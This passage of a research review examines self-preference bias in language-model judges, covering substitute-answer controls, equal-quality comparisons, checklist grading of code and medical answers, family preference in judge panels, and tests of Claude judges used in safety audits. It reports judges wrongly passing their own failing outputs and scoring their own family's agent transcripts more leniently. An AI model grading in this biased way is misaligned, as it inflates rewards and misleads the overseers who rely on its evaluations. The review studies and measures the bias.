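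### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues test this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than an opponent's and find a third model whose answer was also worse than the opponent's. The judge then compares the opponent's answer with its own and, separately, with the third model's. It sees each pair in both orders, and the researchers average the probabilities across orders and, if several models qualify as substitutes, across those models.

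Self-preference is the probability the judge gives its own wrong answer minus the probability it gives the substitute, a wrong answer from another model. If these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, the self-preference is 0.05. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is further above zero than chance would easily explain.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in all. The four were Wei-Lin Chen's group's experiment, Zhi-Yuan Chen's group's experiment, the news-summary experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and a reading-comprehension test from the study that replaced words with synonyms. The table below shows some of the results. The substitute column is the first percentage minus the difference that Roytburg and colleagues report.

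| Judge | Task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for the substitute | Difference (points) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 | 873 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
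| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

The half-billion-parameter Qwen model has a very high DBG score but no self-preference. It gives any bad answer, its own or another model's, a probability of about 50%, as expected from a judge that can't tell the difference. Gemma-2-9B gives its own worse answers more than twice the probability it gives the substitutes. The control also changes which judges look worst. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B picks its own failing code less often than most other judges do, but its self-preference is the largest after the control.

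### How much self-preference remains

Roytburg and colleagues report their main figures inconsistently. In the abstract, they report that 51% of "examples" from earlier findings remain statistically significant, and the sentence can be read to mean that these examples cover 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In the introduction, they report instead that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of self-preference, that 50% of experiments lose significance, and that 44% show no bias or a negative bias.

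The full results support the introduction's use of 89.6% as the average relative fall in self-preference after the control. The average is 89.6% without the four news-summary results and 93.5% with them. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 (52%) have significant self-preference after the control, 21 (39%, not 44%) fall to zero or below, and the remaining five are positive but not significant.

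That average includes results that go from positive to negative, which count as falls of more than 100%. Among the 28 combinations that remain significant, the average fall is about 75%, leaving a self-preference of about 10 points. The fall is also measured from the full probability a judge gives its own worse answers, and even a judge indifferent to authorship would give such answers some probability. The average measures how much of a judge's credit to its own bad answers it would also have given to another model's bad answers. It does not show that nine-tenths of the effect of self-preference on win rates was an illusion.

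A preference of 10 points applies only to comparisons that the judge's answer should lose. If those make up 40% of the total, the judge's win rate for itself rises by four points. That is small compared with some of the raw figures for self-preference, but it could still matter for a training method that raises the win rate by five points. Any undeserved credit that a judge gives its better answers would add to the four points, and Roytburg and colleagues' significance test does not cover those answers.

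### Are the substitutes a fair comparison?

The control assumes that the two bad answers are equally bad, but the reference verdict shows only that both are worse than the opponent's. One mathematics answer might have a small mistake in the last line while the other makes no sense, and a good judge should give the first more credit, whoever wrote it.

The news-summary results probably suffer from this problem. GPT-4 preferred the substitutes' losing summaries to its own by 22.8 points on XSUM and 17.8 on CNN/DailyMail, which guessing would not produce. The substitutes were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which are all more recent than GPT-4 and may have written better summaries. In addition, GPT-5, another OpenAI model, provided the reference verdicts. If GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's summaries, the ones it still ranked below the opponent's would be unusually poor. The result is a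 reason to doubt the original finding of strong self-preference in GPT-4, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 undervalues its own summaries.

Roytburg and colleagues checked the quality of the substitutes in several ways. Across judges and datasets, a judge's win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of its substitutes, so strong judges tended to have strong substitutes. They also repeated the mathematics, factual and programming tests with two stricter selection rules, one keeping only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy and the other keeping only substitutes that had made the same error as the judge.

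The remaining preference could also come from a judge making the same mistake when it answers a question and when it votes, and the same-error check addresses this too. A judge that wrongly favors C on a multiple-choice question will vote for its own C over an opponent's correct B, but will be less likely to vote for a substitute that chose D. This would look like self-preference even if the judge had no bias toward its own responses. It would also explain why strong models vote for their own wrong answers so often, since their errors are more likely to be confident ones. When the substitute also chose C, a preference for C can't explain why the judge votes for its own response more often than for the substitute.

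With same-error substitutes, self-preference averaged 13.5 points over the three datasets for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 4.4, 11.6 and 12.8 with all substitutes. A shared belief about the answer therefore does not explain the preference in these three judges, though it may explain part of it in Qwen2.5-72B. With the two substitutes closest in accuracy, the estimates were 2.1, 3.9 and 7.9 points, and only the Qwen2.5-72B estimate was more than twice its standard error.

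The checks are less reassuring for the other judges. Roytburg and colleagues report that only two models changed sign, but four of the eleven do not keep the same sign across the three ways of choosing substitutes. The averages also differ from the main results. For example, Gemma-2-27B's self-preference is −6.8 points in this check with all substitutes, but its three results in the main analysis are all positive and average 3.6. The evidence for self-preference is fairly good for the strongest Qwen and Llama judges, but even the direction is uncertain for many of the smaller ones.

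The substitute answer may also come from a model in the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen answers equally, replacing its own answer with another Qwen model's will make the difference vanish, even though the judge is biased towards both. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without substitutes from the judge's family, and the overall results hardly changed. If judges strongly favoured their own family, excluding these substitutes should have raised the estimates, unless they were only a small share of the total. The check is indirect because it doesn't compare how a judge treats models from its own family with how it treats equally good models from other families.

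Small samples also limit these tests, because strong models make few errors. The harmful self-preference of Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 was measured on 20 examples. Results also vary widely between opponents. Qwen2.5-14B's self-preference on MATH500 was 30.2 points against GPT-3.5 and −6.8 against Mistral-Small. A result that loses significance may still reflect bias. Qwen2.5-7B had a self-preference of 9.4 points on MATH500, close to the average among the significant results, but with 29 examples the p-value was 0.051.

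In the AlpacaEval results, Qwen2.5-0.5B has 1,476 examples against a single opponent, although Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues sampled only 500 questions. They apparently counted the same question several times, which would make the p-values too small. This matters little for Gemma-2-9B, whose difference is large, but it matters more for translation results with differences of about three points.

Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether judges were equally unsure in the two comparisons, using entropy, which is highest when the judge gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and zero when it is certain. A judge's entropy on its own bad answers correlated at 0.85 with its entropy on the substitutes. The researchers take this as support for the view that much measured self-preference comes from hard questions. The correlation is weak evidence about preference itself, since a judge that gives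 its own answer a probability of 0.7 in one comparison and the substitute 0.3 in the other has the same entropy in both.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compare only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models, most of them from 2025, answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25 points, the smallest step on the scale. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers, chosen to be hard to tell apart, into groups of equal quality. Their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs.

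Each model then judged its own answer against equally good ones by other models, once in each order. The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline comes from pairs of equally good answers that other models wrote. One answer in each pair is the target, and the baseline is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the target both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, for a bias of 0.307.

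| Judge | Picks its own answer in both orders | Picks another model's target answer in both orders | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.152 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.060 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

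Eight of the twenty judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had no significant bias. On pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, seven judges picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, and four of those were close to guessing. Among the other thirteen, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08 and three were in between. The quality of a model's answers had no clear relationship with its bias.

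Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes a judge's general preferences for length and style. But their baseline counts every pair twice, with each answer as the target once, so it equals half the share of pairs in which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A preference for length therefore cancels out of the baseline. Subtracting the baseline corrects for judges that change their verdict with the order, but not for length bias in a judge that writes long answers.

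The negative result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have a similar cause, if its answers lacked features that most judges favour. One could test this by checking whether other judges also reject Claude's answers in the same pairs. Ansari and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their medical experiment, where even Anthropic's more recent Claude Opus 5 favoured its own answers.

Yang and colleagues agree with Roytburg and colleagues that self-preference differs greatly between judges and that many have none once the comparison is controlled, but their results for individual models differ. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B has a self-preference of 6.8 points with Roytburg and colleagues' substitute control and −6.0 points with Yang and colleagues' equal-quality pairs. Roytburg and colleagues use only the judge's worse answers and record probabilities, while Yang and colleagues count only verdicts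 that stay the same when the answers are swapped. Llama-3.1-8B kept the same verdict in only about 16% of the baseline pairs, so its result depends heavily on how reversals are treated.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found less harmful self-preference in judges that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. They tested both ordinary models and DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which had learned to reason at length. A judge has little opportunity to notice its own error when it must immediately answer A, B or tie, but it may notice the error if it reworks the problem first.

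Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, asking five ordinary models to reason step by step before voting. They describe the results as inconsistent and report that self-preference rose on MMLU. The raw votes did rise for four of the five judges, but once the substitute votes are subtracted, self-preference on MMLU was lower with reasoning for all five. Across the three datasets, it was lower in 11 of 15 cases, and the average fell from 6.6 points to 4.4. Mathematics was the exception, with Qwen2.5-14B rising from −2.8 to 18.4. The comparison is rough because the numbers of examples differ greatly between the runs with and without reasoning, but it is more favourable to reasoning than the paper's summary.

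Results on open-ended questions are less encouraging. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compared three 32-billion-parameter models built on the same Qwen base. The ordinary version had a DBG score of 2.6 points, a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 4.8, and QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own reasoning model, had 0.6. QwQ's score may be low partly because the outside judges already gave its answers a 92.4% win rate, which left little room for QwQ to give them a higher one. Yang and colleagues found that asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes raised its bias slightly.

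Rewriting the answers had a larger effect in the experiments on open-ended questions. When Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2, and the 70-billion-parameter version's score fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Training two different models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both. Both results fit the familiarity explanation, because each change makes the two models' answers more alike.

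Yang and colleagues instead changed the prompt to have the judge decide which answer is better on each of the five quality dimensions before giving an overall verdict, so that a familiar style is less likely to determine the whole judgment. They tested this on four judges with high self-preference, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat accounts for much of that, with a fall of 69.9%. The average fall for the other three, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models, was below 20%.

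## Self-preference when models grade by checklist

In rubric grading, a judge reads one answer and decides whether it meets each criterion on a list, rather than forming an overall impression as it does for pairwise verdicts and 1-to-10 scores. A criterion might be that the answer contains no commas, or that it tells an unconscious patient's family to go to hospital. The score is the share of criteria the answer meets, sometimes with more weight on the important ones.

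There are good reasons to expect less self-preference from checklist grading. The judge sees only one answer, so order can't affect the verdict, and it gives no numerical score that it could inflate. A narrow question should also reduce the influence of a familiar style.

Researchers also use checklists as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the policy's reward increases with each criterion the judge marks as met. If the judge is the policy itself or a related model, and it marks unmet criteria as met, training reinforces those failures. If the same model also served as evaluator, its errors would inflate the reported gain.

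### Counting false passes

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), José Pombal, Ricardo Rei and André Martins tested twelve models as judges, most of them from 2025: three Gemma 3 models, two Llama 4 models, three Qwen 3 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and open-weight GPT-oss-120B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. All twelve answered the same prompts, then graded their own and one another's answers.

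Programs supply the reference verdicts on two of the three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. For LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the researchers used 177 recent problems with 5,685 tests and turned each test into a criterion, so the judge has to work out whether the code would pass. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, many of which involve matters of opinion such as tone. Its reference verdict is a majority vote of five judges, one from each developer.

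A false pass is a criterion that an answer fails but the judge marks as met. Let F(J, G) be the share of model G's failed criteria that judge J passes. The study's measure of self-preference is

F(J, J) ÷ the average of F(J, G) over all models G from other families.

Suppose a judge's own answers fail 50 criteria and the judge wrongly marks 10 of them as passed, a rate of 20%. If its rates of the same error for three unrelated models are 5%, 10% and 15%, their average is 10% and the ratio is 2. A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1. The measure builds on harmful self-preference, in which a judge gives credit to its own wrong answers, by adding a comparison with how it treats other models' wrong answers.

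### A ratio of twenty

The ratios on LiveCodeBench range from 0.83 to 20.15. The table shows eight of the twelve judges. Its last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many more false passes each judge gave its own code than it would have given at its rate for unrelated models, as a percentage of all 5,685 tests.

| Judge | Accuracy | False passes, own code | False passes, unrelated models' code | Ratio | Extra credit to itself (points) |
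|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −0.2 |

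GPT-5 can be 97% accurate and still miss many of its own failures because it has so few of them. Its code failed 337 tests, about half a percent of the roughly 68,000 verdicts it gave, and it wrongly passed 128 of these failures. The ratio is so high mainly because GPT-5 almost never passes other models' failing code. Llama 4 Maverick, a more lenient judge, passes 57.9% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not exceed 1.73 even if it passed all of its own.

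The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much a judge distorts a score. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 give themselves about the same extra credit, two points, even though one's ratio is eleven times the other's. Maverick gives itself more than three times as much extra credit. For training, the 38% matters more than the two points, because a strong policy already passes most tests and further training has to correct the remaining failures. GPT-5 as its own critic would reward more than a third of those failures.

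On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only two are clearly distinguishable from 1. The highest, GPT-5's 1.47, is based on just 7 false passes among 32 failures. Several judges pass nearly everything on this benchmark. Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failed responses and 95.8% of unrelated models', so it could have shown almost no bias even if it had one.

### Whether a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot

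A bug in otherwise good code is harder to find than a program that does nothing useful, so any judge might pass more of GPT-5's failures. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how accurately all twelve judges graded them. Strong models' failures fell more often in the hard groups, which contained 65% of GPT-5's failed tests and 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four reported groups and zero in the easiest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed between 1.3 and 2.8. GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, so difficulty may account for much of its overall ratio of 5.97.

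They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failures as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 209 and 247 shared failures. For GPT-5 against GPT-oss-120B on all failures, the same analysis gives a ratio of 5.5, which is hard to reconcile with the ratio of about 1.7 in the study's main results.

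Neither check rules out that GPT-5 misreads a problem both when it writes the code and when it grades, and the study lacks the same-error control that Roytburg and colleagues used. The results for the two OpenAI models suggest that this control could matter. GPT-oss-120B passed about 30% of GPT-5's failures but only 20% of its own, and GPT-5 passed about 22% of GPT-oss-120B's. Either shared misunderstandings or a preference for models in the same family would produce these results. The distinction matters less in training, because a critic that shares the policy's misunderstandings rewards the policy's errors even if the critic doesn't prefer its own text.

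More reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before grading, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio was between 1.5 and 1.7 at every level of reasoning effort. As with GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, part of Claude's increase may come from the denominator, since a more careful judge passes fewer of other models' failures. The higher ratio therefore doesn't show that Claude passed more of its own failures.

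### Medical criteria and the final score

The ratios are much closer to 1 on HealthBench. GPT-5 has the highest, 1.54, with a false-pass rate of 8.3% on its own answers and 5.4% on those of unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick has the lowest, 0.71, with rates of 17.0% and 24.1%. Gemma 3 4B is at 1.16 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.93.

Pombal and colleagues also measured how far each judge moved each model's score on HealthBench's 100-point scale. They took the judge's score minus the five-judge vote's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference over all twelve models to remove general leniency. The largest increases were from Gemma 3 4B, which raised its own score by 10.9 points, and GPT-5, which raised its own by 4.6. Seven of the other ten judges moved their own scores by about a point or less, and five of the twelve lowered their own.

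Maverick's score barely moved (−0.2 points), even though its ratio was below 1. It wrongly passed a smaller share of its own failed criteria than of other models', but its answers failed more criteria than most. It therefore gave itself 4,271 false passes, almost the same as the 4,288 it gave the average unrelated model.

GPT-5's 4.6 points probably overstate its bias a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also scored GPT-5 higher than the vote did, by 1.9 and 1.0 points, which suggests that GPT-5's score from the vote was slightly too low. But the vote included GPT-oss-120B, and if that model favored GPT-5 as a member of its own family, the comparison would hide some of GPT-5's bias. When the researchers recalculated the vote without OpenAI models, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. GPT-5 leads the next model by eight points in the original vote,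 so grading itself would not change its rank in this group, but four or five points would be enough to reorder several of the models below it.

Self-preference varied somewhat with the type of criterion. In a statistical model of the HealthBench verdicts, it was stronger on criteria about emergency referrals and global health, where the odds of a false pass on the judge's own answer were about twice as high as for the baseline theme. The estimate for communication was even larger, but so uncertain that the true increase could be slight or huge. Criteria that describe a fault to avoid raised the odds by only 8%.

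### Checklists against pairs, and a committee of judges

Pombal and colleagues had nine open-weight judges apply the same IFEval criteria in four ways: grading one criterion at a time, grading all of them at once, giving a single overall score, and choosing between two answers. For pairs in which a given answer should lose, they counted how often the judge gave it a win or a tie. Self-preference was clearly strongest when the judge compared two answers. Grading by checklist showed no less self-preference than giving a single score, and grading one criterion at a time produced slightly more bias than grading all of them together.

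When the nine judges graded one criterion at a time, their ratios on this measure ranged from 1.01 to 1.20. Between 88% and 98% of the errors in favour of a judge's own answer turned a loss into a tie, so a checklist judge seldom declared its own worse answer the winner. The researchers suggest that a direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to identify its own answer, which is consistent with the finding that models recognise their own text better when they have two texts to compare. Pairwise judging also reveals slight preferences, because a judge that slightly favours its own style must act on that preference whenever two answers are close.

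As a possible remedy, the study tested a committee made up of the largest judge from each developer, with a majority deciding each criterion. The ratios below come from LiveCodeBench.

| Whose code | Ratio with that model as the only judge | Ratio with the committee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
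| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so the committee can pass one of its failures only if at least two other judges do. The remaining 4.18 is therefore better evidence that GPT-5's mistakes are hard to catch, or that judges make the same errors, than that GPT-5's self-preference still affected the result. It also implies that some of the original 20.15 did not come from GPT-5 judging itself. On IFEval, the committee's ratios were mostly lower than the individual judges' ratios, but none of the reductions was large enough to rule out chance.

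The study attributes the improvement mainly to accurate members and, to a lesser extent, to a mix of families. Its regression does not support this. The regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio after a vote, and its coefficient on accuracy is positive, so groups of more accurate judges had higher average self-preference. The paper also recommends dropping criteria on which judges disagree, which lowered the ratios on IFEval. This seems doubtful as a way to compare strong models, because the disputed criteria are probably often the ones that distinguish them.

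### Removing the rubric and revealing the names

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues uses newer models and a looser rubric, which scores answers from 0 to 5 on each of accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Each judge scores all eight answers to a question before ranking them. The table shows how many places higher each judge ranked its own answers than the other seven judges did on average, the same comparison for the rubric scores, and how much the ranking difference changed when the judges could see which model wrote each answer.

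| Judge | Self-preference in rank | Self-preference in score (0–5) | Change in rank measure with names shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
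| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen if Terra marks everyone's answers strictly. Raw scores reflect both a judge's strictness and its preferences, but ranking removes the effect of strictness because every judge assigns the same eight places.

On a random 100 questions, the researchers removed the five criteria and asked the judges only for a ranking by overall quality. Average self-preference was 1.26 places, against 1.22 in the main experiment, and seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured themselves. Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design is not an effective tool against self-preference, but the experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. Even with the rubric, judges ranked by overall clinical judgment and did not have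 to follow their own scores, so the ranking was a general impression in both conditions. A fairer test would compare that kind of ranking with one calculated from yes-or-no criteria.

Showing the names lowered average self-preference from 1.24 to 1.15 places on 200 questions. The drop is small but unlikely to be chance, though only Claude Opus 5's individual change remains significant after correction for multiple tests. By contrast, Chae and colleagues found that labelling a text "your own selection" raised its score. That label tells the judge the text is its own, while a name such as "gpt-5.6-sol" does so only if the judge recognises the name as its own. Hiding names does little to prevent self-preference, because nearly all of it was present when the judges had only the text.

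Judges ranked answers from their own family, including their own answers, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average cannot separate family preference from self-preference, but combining it with the average from the main measure gives a rough estimate of each. Let a be how much higher a model ranks its own answer than unrelated judges do, and b how much higher its sibling ranks that answer than unrelated judges do. The family result means that (a + b)/2 = 1.27. The sibling is one of the seven other judges in the main measure, so a − b/7 = 1.22. Solving the two equations gives a ≈ 1.39 and b ≈ 1.16. If both published figures are simple averages over the eight models, a sibling favours an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it does.

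The same eight models also played the physician in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient. Self-preference was about half as large here, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the judges saw more of the conversation. The measure depends little on quality. For example, Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first of the eight after two turns and last after eight, but its self-preference fell only from 0.62 to 0.41.

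### A developer's tests of its own judges

Anthropic uses Claude models to score transcripts of other Claude models in its automated safety audits, so it has a practical reason to measure self-preference. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published in February 2026, describes a test for this. A weaker model produced transcripts of an agent at work, some including unacceptable actions such as misleading the user or escalating its own permissions. The judge read that the transcript came from Claude in some cases and from another frontier model in others, then scored how safe the behaviour was on a ten-point scale.

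Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored transcripts with the Claude label measurably more leniently, especially when the system prompt reminded them that they were Claude. The difference was less than 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was in between, with noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that an earlier version of that model showed a difference of less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

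These figures are reassuring only about the effect of labels. Anthropic used transcripts that none of the tested models had written, so that a judge's response to its own text would not affect the result. The medical study found self-preference in both of its Claude judges even with no names shown, which a label test would miss. A Claude judge could ignore the word "Claude" and still be lenient with a Claude transcript because it shares the idea of acceptable behaviour held by the model that wrote it.

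In the Sonnet 4.6 system card, Anthropic compares its models with other developers' by averaging the scores of three judges from different providers. Its internal audits of Claude models still rely on a Claude judge, which was Opus 4.5 for that card. A judge's preference for its own model family would distort comparisons between two Claude models less, since both would benefit, but it could still bias an absolute score for how often Claude misbehaves.

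## Preference for the same model family in a panel of judges

In the medical rankings, a sibling model seemed to favour an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it did, but that estimate came from averages that mix family preference with self-preference. Awuni and colleagues designed an experiment to measure family preference alone, and report that no judge scored its own text. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of four open-weight families released in 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI.

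Each of the four families supplied one answer to each of 194 prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. One judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. The prompts came from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench, a benchmark of requests from real users. Awuni and colleagues dropped a fifth family, Falcon, because its judge rated 88.5% of comparisons as ties, compared with an average of 3.4% for the other judges. They had set the criteria for excluding a family before calculating any results.

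An answer scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. If the judge picks a different winner in each order, both answers get 0.5. A judge's support for a family is the average of these scores over the 582 comparisons that include that family's answer. Each comparison splits one point between two answers, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

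### Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge

An obvious way to measure family preference is to take a judge's support for its own family and subtract its average support for the other three. This mixes in the quality of the answers. To see why, write the support that judge j gives candidate family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc.

Here b_c is how far the panel as a whole places family c above or below 0.5, and g_jc is any extra support for c from judge j. The b terms sum to zero over the four families. The g terms sum to zero over the four candidates for each judge and over the four judges for each candidate.

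A judge from family f gives its own family 0.5 + b_f + g_ff. Its support adds up to 2, so it gives the other three families an average of 0.5 − (b_f + g_ff)/3. The difference is

(4/3)(b_f + g_ff).

The b_f term makes a judge look biased when its family simply writes good answers, and it hides the bias of a judge whose family writes poor ones. The statistic doesn't depend on the other judges' verdicts, since it always equals 4/3 of the amount by which the judge's support for its own family exceeds 0.5.

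Awuni and colleagues instead hold the candidate family fixed and change the judge. The judge from family f still gives its own family 0.5 + b_f + g_ff, while the other three judges give that family an average of 0.5 + b_f − g_ff/3. Now b_f cancels, leaving

(4/3)g_ff.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Faulty statistic | Corrected statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
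| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The faulty statistic is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other families. It is 0.160 for the Qwen judge (0.620 minus 0.460) and −0.004 for the Yi judge (0.497 minus 0.501), which makes the Yi judge look unbiased. But the other judges also rate Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. The Qwen and Yi judges each support their own family by 0.076 more than those judges do. Across the four families, the correlation with the strength of the family's answers is 0.95 for the faulty statistic and −0.24 for the corrected one.

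Both statistics give the same average over all four families, 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4), because the b terms cancel. This is somewhat more than the advantage a model would have with a related judge over a neutral one, because the other judges were choosing between the candidate and their own family's answer in a third of their comparisons, and their preference for their own family lowered the candidate's support. If every judge raises support for its own family by the same amount, that amount is 5.0 points.

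### Does quality explain the difference?

Awuni and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the verdicts, with a coefficient for how much a shared family raises the odds of support. The coefficient was 0.270 when the model included no other variables. It rose to 0.301 after they accounted for the strength of each family, similarity in style, length, the type of task, and which families supplied the judge and the two answers.

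The panel's own verdicts supplied the measure of strength, so Awuni and colleagues also collected human labels from three researchers in natural language processing, who compared 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one researcher under criteria set in advance, partly for low agreement with the other two. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs (66.5%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the pairs that could be matched to the panel's verdicts, the same-family coefficient was 0.370 before adding the human label and 0.382 after.

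This test is weaker than it seems because all four judges saw the same answers, so differences in quality can't explain why one judge supports a family more than another judge does. Quality controls can't rule out that a judge understands its own family's answers better and is right to support them. As in the medical experiment, though, that can't be true of every judge, because the four judges' support for their own families adds up to 2.20, and the correct figures would add up to 2.

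The main runs used compressed versions of the larger judges. Awuni and colleagues repeated the test with the smaller judges at higher numerical precision, got 6.6 points, and present this as a replication. The close match with the main result is partly luck, because the smaller judges gave 4.6 points in compressed form. Self-preference may also have affected the repeat, which used the same answers. Each family had only two models, so if the larger judges didn't write the answers they scored in the main runs, the smaller models presumably did, and then scored their own text in the repeat.

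### How much does familiarity account for?

Awuni and colleagues tested whether the familiarity explanation extends to other models in the judge's family. They had each judge calculate the probability of the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to typical per-token probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25.

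They then added the difference in log-probability between the two answers to the statistical model. This reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Sharing a family with the judge now raised an answer's odds of support by 12%, down from about 35%. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

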